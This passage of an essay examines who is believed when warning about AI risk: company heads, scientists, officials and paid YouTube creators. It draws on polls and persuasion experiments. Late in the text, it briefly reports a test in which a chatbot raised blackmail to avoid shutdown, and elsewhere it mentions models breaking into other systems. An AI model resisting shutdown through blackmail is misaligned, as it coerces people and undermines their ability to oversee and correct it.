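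A separate argument is that companies have a duty to disclose, whether or not the speaker is selfless. A company that believes its product could kill people ought to tell them, just as a drug company ought to report side effects. Amodei had made a similar case in a June essay. According to The Decoder, he rejected the idea that the AI industry merely had a public relations problem and described openness about real risks as democratic accountability at work.

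However, Anthropic decides what to disclose. Its reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* to make the point that a long report can still be incomplete. Embedded evaluators would help if they were free to publish what they found. The duty to disclose is therefore a better argument for giving outsiders access than for listening to chief executives.

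The remaining argument is that warnings cost these speakers money, which would make the speakers more believable because, as discussed earlier, they would be arguing against their own interest. This argument fits Coxon best. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but they gave him a reason to keep quiet, unless he expected frightening talk to raise OpenAI's value. He did gain fame, which can be valuable.

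Altman's claim is much weaker. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports his explanation that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety before an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Delaying an IPO for safety would be an expensive signal, but this IPO had already been slipping for months. The Decoder (2026), relaying a *New York Times* report, described advisers who wanted to wait until 2027 because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX's shares had done badly after its own IPO. The main reason appeared to be that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, up from $730 billion at the last private valuation. In August, OpenAI's finance chief had already told employees that it "will be a public company in 2027", though possibly sooner.

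None of this shows that Altman was insincere about the danger. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that Altman told *Time* in August, before Coxon resigned, that OpenAI was slowing down. But the delay was likely anyway, so it is poor evidence of sacrifice.

Amodei gave up even less here. Two days after his essay, Anthropic's IPO plans seemed unchanged. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company would begin marketing its shares as early as mid-October, and other reports of a valuation around $2 trillion.

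Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on September 14, according to The Straits Times, and Business Today reported that the call for a slowdown had led many investors to sell. The drop is consistent with the view that slower AI development would be bad for business, but it does not show that the warnings hurt the people who gave them. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, and Nvidia's chief executive was arguing against the warnings. The drop was also only one day's trading, and Trump and Huang were making news that day as well.

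### The charge of hype and self-interest

In posts that WYSO quotes, Sacks accused Altman and Amodei of self-interest. He told them to "go ahead" and slow down, to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and to stop presenting their motives as purely altruistic. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

Sacks is probably right that they had this motive, but it does little to discredit the warning. A company that fears lawsuits over a cyberattack must think one could happen, so fear of liability makes it more likely to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't.

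The charge of advertising is more damaging, because a company that wants to look powerful could warn of danger even if there were none. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO. Quartz had made a milder criticism of an essay Amodei published in January, saying it read partly as a positioning statement.

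Some of what happened in September is hard to explain as advertising. If company heads exaggerated the danger to sell their products, they should sound more frightened in public than in private, and Coxon reported the opposite. He is only one witness, but he was attacking the companies, so he had no obvious reason to make their leaders look sincere. It would also be odd to advertise a company by having its head of alignment research say that it has no plan. But a chief executive may both believe a warning and see its commercial value, and nothing in the record rules that out for Amodei or Altman.

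The remaining suspicion is that the companies wanted favourable rules. Amodei and other executives asked the US government to exempt them from antitrust law so that they could coordinate on safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, a Greek article that draws on *The Washington Post*. Antitrust law exists partly because competitors who agree to limit production usually do so at their customers' expense. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also supported keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. That would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

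Amodei acknowledges the suspicion, writing that Anthropic has long faced accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which is the bending of rules in favour of the companies they are meant to restrain. He would presumably answer Sacks that a company that slows down alone just falls behind, so only an agreement helps. That is a reasonable reply, and it explains why he needs the exemption. But he also promises that coordinated pacing would come "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Because the plan is designed to leave his company no worse off, proposing it does not count as arguing against his own interest, and the public has to judge it on its merits.

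Huang deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei. Tiền Phong points out that Nvidia profits directly from investment in AI, so the outcome of the debate over the speed of development affects its sales. Anyone who knew that could have predicted Huang's position, whatever the facts about AI. A listener who ignores Amodei because of his interests should ignore Huang too, which leaves only the incidents themselves and speakers who own no shares.

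Critics who are more worried than Amodei object that he decides which options sound reasonable. His January essay criticised people who had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and had called for extreme actions without enough evidence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi praised much of that essay but complained that it narrowed the range of actions under discussion and put down anyone who spoke more plainly. thezvi read it as telling people to take extinction seriously but not to ask for anything that required too great a sacrifice.

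Something similar happened to Coxon's message in September. He had written that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but described Anthropic as a "most responsible player" and said that Coxon had been calling out the industry as a whole. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei's essay said that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. The next day, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, called for action and said that the country should "slow down, as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Company heads gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and also the language of slowing down rather than halting.

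The companies did not control the whole debate. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, which went well beyond anything the companies wanted. But House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted the industry to take the lead, and Superville and Tang quote him as saying that "we don't need everybody to panic right now".

The last objection is that these speakers ask for trust while they keep building the technology they warn about. Anthropic filed a draft for its IPO and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, in the same month that Amodei published his defence of openness. Amodei answers that if careful companies don't build AI, humanity loses its benefits or authoritarian governments get it first. Coxon, who had heard that kind of argument as an insider, told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it could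 help to justify pushing ahead.

By mid-September, the companies' firmest public statements were promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators access. These promises are worth more than the essays and posts because outsiders can check whether the companies keep them.

### Polls before and after

If the warnings changed what Americans think about AI in general, polls taken before and after September 8 should differ. Quinnipiac University asked people in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

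| Quinnipiac poll | Adults interviewed | Margin of error | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2026 | 1,397 | ±3.3 points | 55% |
| September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 | ±3.5 points | 53% |

The March figures come from Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, and the September ones from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 4.8 points, so a 2-point drop could easily be due to chance. Opinion on this question moved much more before the warnings, rising 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

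That earlier rise shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. It was about a point a month, and had it continued, the September figure would have been around 61%, 8 points higher than the actual one. It is more plausible that the rise had already stopped, or that the events of those six months pulled opinion in different directions, than that a week of talk about extinction reassured people, as crediting the warnings with the gap would imply.

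The question may also be the wrong one for detecting an effect, because a person can use a chatbot happily every day and still think that AI might end humanity. In the September release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Without results for the same question from before September 8, we can't tell whether that figure is higher than it would otherwise have been. In the same release, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself as a threat, although Coxon had talked mostly about losing control of AI.

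Other pollsters surveyed the public sooner. Public First questioned 2,064 adults for *Politico* from September 13 to 15, while Trump was making his remarks. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Forty-eight percent supported a pause in development, and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. That is close to what Amodei had proposed, but it is also the middle option, which people often choose when unsure.

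Polls differ on how politically divided people are about the risks of AI. In the *Politico* poll, people on the right and the left were equally likely, at 17%, to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Republicans may have followed the president in the meantime, but the questions were so different that the gap could have been there all along.

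Even a clear rise in worry would have had too many possible causes to attribute it to the warnings. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Communities across the country were fighting data centres, and 65% of Americans had already opposed having one nearby in March. Both parties were also campaigning for the midterm elections. People who heard Coxon and Amodei in September often heard Trump and Huang as well, so the polls measured reactions to both sides of an argument. Most importantly, there was no comparable group of Americans who had lived through the same summer without hearing the warnings.

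The September poll shows that people can want what company heads ask for without trusting them. In it, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. At least 60% must therefore have held both opinions, and their distrust may be a reason they wanted the standards.

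## Scientists, officials, campaigners and video creators as speakers

People who would rather not hear about AI from someone with shares in an AI company can turn to university scientists, elected officials, campaign groups or, increasingly, people who make videos for a living. These speakers have drawbacks too. Scientists disagree with one another, officials belong to parties, people expect campaigners to argue for their cause, and video creators mostly repeat what others have told them.

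### Two ways for a scientist to speak

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Both have warned, in quite different ways, that AI could end in catastrophe.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and he mostly speaks for himself. In December 2024, the month he received the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. A number like that is easy to remember and repeat, but it is hard to know what went into it. Earlier that year, Hinton had explained that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave a lower figure because other people thought the risk was smaller. Adjusting for colleagues' opinions is sensible, but if several scientists do it, their public estimates are no longer independent, and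 listeners who treat them as separate evidence will give too much weight to their agreement.

Bengio has given personal estimates too, but his largest piece of public communication is the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley Park meeting in 2023. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. The report reviews the evidence and recommends no policies. It said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is probably an accurate account of expert opinion, but it is hard to turn into a headline. Experiments on other topics suggest that admitting such disagreement slightly weakens a message without making the speaker less credible.

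*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) starts from four roles for scientists that the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished in a 2007 book. A pure scientist publishes research and leaves policy alone. A science arbiter answers factual questions from others. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice, while an honest broker sets out the range of choices and lets others decide.

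In Pielke's terms, the safety report is mostly science arbitration, with some honest brokering where it compares ways of reducing risks. Hinton's probability estimate is not advocacy, since it doesn't include a policy recommendation, but he becomes an advocate when he calls for regulation. Pielke worried most about scientists who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. A frightening probability makes that easy to do, because many listeners will take "20%" as a call to stop AI development.

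Hinton's personal manner probably does his credibility little harm. In van Eck and van der Meer's *Narratives of hope and concern?* (2025), 882 Americans read blog posts by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he wrote that he was extremely scared, in others that he was confident, and in the rest he expressed no feelings. Some versions also included a story about his children's school closing in a heatwave. Neither the feelings nor the story significantly lowered his credibility.

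Scientists' views may also be closer to the public's than those of other prominent speakers. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 330 Americans with interviews of 100 people whom *Time* had named as influential in AI. The academics on the list shared more of the public's hopes and fears than the list as a whole did.

### Whether taking sides costs a scientist credibility

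Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear the public will trust them less. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this fear in a 2014 experiment, published in 2017. A co-author describes it in The Conversation article *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The researchers varied the post, from a description of new evidence to a call for a specific policy.

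Wilson lost credibility only in the version where he called for more nuclear power plants. Calling for action in general did not reduce his credibility, and neither did calling for lower emissions from coal plants. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he took a position.

The test was mild, because participants never saw the interview itself and a single post is easy to ignore. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the result but warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

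A follow-up helps explain why nuclear power was the exception. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 Americans read a newspaper opinion piece by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Wilson gave only information, or also called for a law to warn the public, or also called for a law to compel some remedy. His credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale when he called for compulsory annual flu shots, but rose by 0.26 when he called for compulsory measures against severe weather. On climate change, calling for public warnings raised it by 0.29, and calling for compulsion made no difference. Readers seem to have marked Wilson down more for policies they disliked than for having an opinion.

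In the Netherlands, Van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 people a professor's text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he stuck to the facts, and in the other he told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Advocacy made him slightly more credible on average, but it also divided readers a little, since those less concerned about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the neutral professor. People who read the advocate's version felt no more called to do anything about their gardens.

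Protest puts a scientist's credibility at more risk than writing does. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which each participant read about two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first, a scientist who attended rallies scored 5.44 out of 7 for competence, compared with 5.65 for one who gave public lectures and talked to the media. The gap was much larger in the second, where the activist had been arrested while trying to block a train. Participants' confidence in that scientist's findings averaged 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for a scientist who taught and did research. They were also less willing to act on the activist's cause, and trusted other scientists in the field a little less.

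Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no such loss among 2,856 Americans who read about protests against oil and gas drilling, though the protesting scientists also did not win more support for their policy. But as Thürmer and colleagues point out, the study compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who only endorsed it, and included no scientist who did neither. Thürmer's own design probably exaggerates the loss, because it showed people an arrested scientist next to a well-behaved one, a comparison they rarely make in daily life.

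*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this research, almost all of which concerns climate change. It found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines scientists' credibility, and the effects that did appear were modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. If the pattern holds for AI, a professor who asks for safety standards, which are popular, should lose very little credibility. A professor who asks for a ban would lose more with people who oppose bans, and one who blocks the entrance to a data centre would lose the most.

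Beall and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment. When people had been led to think that climate scientists want to inform the public, they trusted an informative message more and a persuasive one less. When they expected persuasion, the pattern reversed. An unexpected purpose therefore reduced trust, whereas in the experiment with the lawyer and the river, an unexpected position made the speaker more convincing. Bengio can therefore both chair a neutral report and call for new rules, provided he makes clear which he is doing at the time.

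### What a joint statement can do

The idea behind joint statements, such as the one-sentence extinction warning of May 2023, is that the public can dismiss one worried scientist as an eccentric but will find it harder to dismiss several hundred.

The theory behind such statements, the gateway belief model, comes from climate research. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed that a message about expert agreement works in steps. A person reads that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and raises their own estimate of how many scientists agree. This makes them slightly more likely to believe in climate change and to worry about it, which in turn raises their support for public action. The first step works because people initially underestimate the agreement. In recent surveys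 in six European countries, the public's average estimate was between 65% and 71%.

Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, reanalysed the 2015 data and objected that people who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, a reply from the researchers who proposed the model, argued that the message changed beliefs directly and support indirectly, through those beliefs.

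An indirect effect of this kind is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers randomly assign only the message and not the later steps. They can be confident that the message raised estimates of scientific agreement. People who believe more strongly in climate change also support more action, but their politics or friends may explain both, in which case strengthening the belief would not necessarily raise support.

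Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested the message on 10,527 people. It raised perceived scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), enough to move an average person above about 68% of the control group. It raised beliefs about climate change by at most 0.10 and worry by about 0.05, and had no direct effect on support for action. The effect on beliefs was therefore at most about a fifth of the effect on perceived agreement. If support in turn rose by a fifth as much as belief, the increase would be around 0.02, too small for even this experiment to detect.

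That result is compatible with both sides' views on whether highlighting a consensus increases support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled earlier studies and concluded that it does. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) added a consensus message to a news article read by some of their 1,048 participants, and found that it raised perceived agreement but changed no other attitude. A campaigner who hopes a list of signatures will change policy should expect at most a tiny effect.

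*Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* notes that researchers have tested the model mainly on climate change, using the 97% figure. Nobody can honestly cite a similar figure for expert agreement on AI and extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two camps: those who see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and those who expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

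In the survey's main table, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. A campaign group could truthfully advertise only the first figure and an industry group only the second, which would give the public opposite impressions of what experts think.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts first. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so teaching everyone the concepts might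 not make more people worry. Only about one in ten experts replied to Field's emails, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the percentages are rough.

Real disagreement among AI experts also weakens the mechanism of the gateway model. The climate message corrects people's underestimate of scientific agreement. If people already suppose that 80% of AI experts fear a catastrophe, an accurate message would lower their estimate. Opponents can also lower people's estimates. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites studies in which people perceived less agreement among scientists after reading material from sceptical organisations or news reports that gave sceptics too much space. Such reports mislead readers about climate change, but a reporter who quotes a scientist from each camp on AI is describing the field correctly.

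The 2023 statement avoided part of this problem because signatories had to agree to very little. It said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so a person who put the risk at 2% could sign it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans in its first survey agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In a second survey, Rethink Priorities asked people for their reasons and sorted the comments of the roughly 330 who disagreed.

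| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| This is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those in the largest group objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". The signatories had made the comparison to show how serious they were, but these readers found it the easiest part of the sentence to reject. Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action on AI. Some of the other answers reflect when they were written. One person could not get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger was far off, which would be harder to argue after the Hugging Face incident.

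### Officials and campaigners

Officials can act on the dangers they describe, so listeners can compare their words with their actions. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, a call his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He was less eager to legislate at home. According to *Business Quarter*, he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. That may be good diplomacy, since one country's law cannot bind foreign laboratories, but it also spares him the drawbacks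 of regulating first. Listeners also judge officials by their party. If conservatives marked down Dr Wilson before he had asked for anything, a Labour prime minister can expect a harsher response from voters who dislike Labour.

Unlike officials, campaigners rarely hold power, and listeners can predict what they will say. But they have usually spent years on the arguments and can answer questions about them. The Harvard event of March 2026 gives some idea of how much that helps. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As described earlier, 89 members of the audience estimated the risk before and after the event. Kestin and Soares also broke down the changes by how much people had known about the subject beforehand. The table leaves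 out one person who had known nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so having more room to move does not explain why the newcomers' estimates changed more. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments Kestin raised, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than other kinds of AI. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard the arguments. Eight of the ten experts did not change their estimates, and the fall in the last row comes from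 the other two.

Over the hour, newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. Campaigners seem to be most persuasive with the listeners who know least, who are also the least likely to challenge a mistake. This audience was also self-selected and sympathetic from the start. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

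### Video creators and borrowed audiences

To reach people who would never attend a talk on AI, campaigners have to use channels those people already watch. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has done this by paying YouTube creators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on the group's own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

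Other groups are doing the same on a larger scale. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in California supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of the content they produced dealt with AI's effects on society. One of these creators, Janet Oganah, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many viewers in Britain and East Africa. Few of these viewers would otherwise hear from people who work on AI safety.

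Video creators have audiences who already like them, but they also bring their own opinions. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts may make him more believable to sceptics, though such doubts are unusual in a paid messenger. Payment is also a weakness, because viewers can attribute the video to the money rather than the facts.

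Competition for attention also affects the content. Drew Spartz, whose channel is about AI safety, made a video about a chatbot that, in a test by Anthropic, raised blackmail as a way to stay switched on. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views, though that number mostly reflects how many people clicked because of that word.

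View counts measure how many times a message was watched, not whether anyone believed it or acted on it. The best evidence that creators can influence their audiences comes from ordinary politics. In *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues report a field experiment in which they encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024. Participants who were paid to keep up with the creators' posts adopted more liberal policy positions. Creators who posted mostly about other subjects had a larger effect per political video than those who posted mostly about politics, and participants trusted them more. That favours a science show over a campaign group's own channel. But the participants followed the same creators for months, which is much more exposure than one sponsored episode provides.

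One proposal from within the AI safety community is to use trusted messengers who are not famous. It is modelled on Climate Outreach, a British charity that surveyed more than 10,000 people, sorted the public into seven groups by core values, and worked out what moves each group and whom it trusts. The charity gives the results away and trains people to use them. An equivalent for AI would train doctors, clergy and members of other professions to talk to sceptical adults who are not looking for information about AI. The proposer, who works in climate communication, expects modest effects, from a few percentage points to the low teens in the targeted groups.

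The idea fits what is known about credibility. Polls show far more trust in medical scientists than in AI scientists, and nobody can predict what a family doctor will say about superintelligence. The weakness is doctors' limited expertise on AI. A doctor who talks about climate change can speak from experience about heatstroke and asthma, and can rely on a scientific consensus for the rest. On AI, the same doctor could speak with authority about chatbots that give medical advice or about patients who confide in them, but would have to take the word of one of Field's two camps on the danger of extinction.

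## How a forecast can make people do less

Scientists, company heads and campaigners often phrase their warnings as forecasts, such as Hinton's 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity within thirty years. A listener can believe a forecast and still do nothing. People board up their windows after a storm warning, but a forecast that one side will easily win an election gives some voters a reason to stay home. The response depends largely on whether people think their own actions could change what happens to them, which they can't judge from a probability alone.

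### Four routes from a forecast to inaction

Complacent people do little because the outcome seems safe or already taken care of, and fatalists because it seems impossible to change. Others think action would work but wait for someone else to take it. Some come to approve of whatever seems inevitable, so they see no reason to prevent it.

A campaigner counting signatures can't tell these people apart, but they differ in how worried they are and in what kind of news should discourage them.

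| Route | What the person thinks | Worry | News that should discourage action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | It will turn out fine | Low | The risk is small |
| Fatalism | It will turn out badly whatever anyone does | Often high | The risk is large and nothing helps |
| Waiting for others | Action would work, but not mine alone | Often high | Others have it in hand, or nobody else is joining in |
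| Approval | It is coming, and it may not be so bad | Falls as the outcome seems likelier | The outcome is almost certain |

Suppose a speaker convinces an audience that a risk is 80% rather than 10%. Complacent people will probably do more in response, while people inclined to fatalism will probably do less. If the two groups are about equally large, the average response may hardly change, and a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that the forecast had no effect.

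### What a single probability leaves out

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) uses a political science formula for deciding whether to vote, taken from Riker and Ordeshook (1968). A person should vote if P × B + D > C, where P is the chance that their vote decides the election, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of doing their duty, and C is the cost of voting. Leaving duty aside, the same reasoning applies to any action. It is worth taking if the change it makes in the chance of a good outcome, multiplied by the value of that outcome, exceeds the cost.

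A headline probability doesn't show how much action would change the risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if governments impose strict safety rules and 60% if they don't, and considers the two courses equally likely. The forecaster's overall estimate is the average, 40%. If a newspaper prints only that figure, its readers won't learn that the rules would cut the risk by 40 percentage points. Another forecaster who thinks the rules would be useless could publish the same number.

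More invented figures show how little the headline has to do with the value of acting.

| Risk with action | Risk without action | Chance that action happens | Headline risk | Difference action makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 90% | 9% | 40 points |
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40 points |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 86% | 40 points |
| 40% | 40% | Any | 40% | None |

The 9% headline can make people complacent and the 86% headline can make them fatalistic, though action would help equally in both cases. The 9% headline is especially dangerous because the figure assumes that people will act. If they relax after reading it and don't act, the risk is 45%.

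A conditional forecast avoids the problem by giving a separate probability for each course of action, here 20% with the rules and 60% without them. This is harder for the forecaster, who has to name the rules and estimate how well they would work. A scientist who does so may also seem to be recommending the rules, which is one reason to prefer the vaguer headline.

Even a conditional forecast can leave an individual with little selfish reason to act. Suppose one letter to a politician raises the chance of the rules by one in ten million. It then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 40% of that, or one in 25 million. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth $10 million to the writer, the letter is worth 40 cents to them, which is less than the value of the time it takes. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the same letter saves 320 lives on average. A person who cares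 about strangers therefore has good reason to write it, even though self-interest alone favors leaving it to others. Getting the public to act on AI thus depends a good deal on altruism or on the duty term in the formula.

People can also forget the condition attached to a forecast. Climate scientists have often modeled a scenario called RCP8.5, in which emissions keep rising steeply. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, this worst case has become implausible, but the public and policymakers assume it is the most likely outcome. A forecaster who publishes "60% without rules" should expect some people to remember only the 60%.

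Nobody seems to have tested the arithmetic directly on AI. The nearest climate experiment is *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised test of personalised letters based on two contrasting futures. The letters appear to have made readers feel more for future generations, but they hardly changed fear or the motivation to act, and had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to charity. Because the letters were stories, people might still respond to a plain comparison of two probabilities, but the result is a reason not to expect much from the contrast alone.

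### Elections that seem already decided

Election forecasts provide the best evidence that a probability can discourage people. Forecasters used to report a candidate's expected share of the vote. Many now report the chance of winning, which is far more lopsided. In Westwood and colleagues' hypothetical Senate race, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning.

They showed 4,151 Americans forecasts of this race, with a randomly chosen lead or deficit for the candidate who shared the reader's views. Each person saw the expected share of the vote, the chance of winning, or both. Those who saw only the chance of winning were 7 points more certain of the result on a 100-point scale. They also expected a more decisive result. People told that the candidate would get 55% of the vote predicted 56.5% on average, while those told that the candidate had an 87% chance of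 winning predicted a vote share of 64.6%. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only the chance of winning gave practically the same number as their prediction of the candidate's vote share.

About 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever forecast they had seen. These answers suggest that the forecasts discouraged almost no one, but saying yes in a survey takes less effort than voting.

Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them into teams for five rounds. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. The researchers randomly set each team's expected share of the vote and its chance of winning, and showed players both before they decided whether to vote. Voting fell as the chance of winning moved away from 50% in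 either direction, by 3.4 percentage points when it was 20 points away and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Changes in the expected share of the vote had no detectable effect.

A player who cared only about money should hardly ever have voted. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so paying $1 to vote made sense only if the vote had at least a one-in-four chance of deciding the round. Many people voted anyway. Westwood and colleagues conclude that players made a rough judgement about whether their vote might matter. Players who were good at probability questions responded much like everyone else, so better mathematics teaching would probably not remove the effect.

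The result combines complacency among players whose team was well ahead with fatalism among those whose team was well behind. It also comes from a game in which players had little at stake and no sense of civic duty, while real voters have other reasons to turn out. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. This difference is smaller than the one in the game, and it is a correlation. In a natural experiment, turnout fell by 12 percentage points in French overseas territories that voted after exit polls from the mainland had come out. But those voters had something close to the actual result, which no forecast about AI can offer.

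Close races raise turnout by the same logic, although campaigns also spend more on them. Field experiments separate the effect of closeness from that of spending by telling randomly chosen people that a race is close. Turnout rose among people who heard this by telephone, but postcards with a similar message had no effect, perhaps because few people read them.

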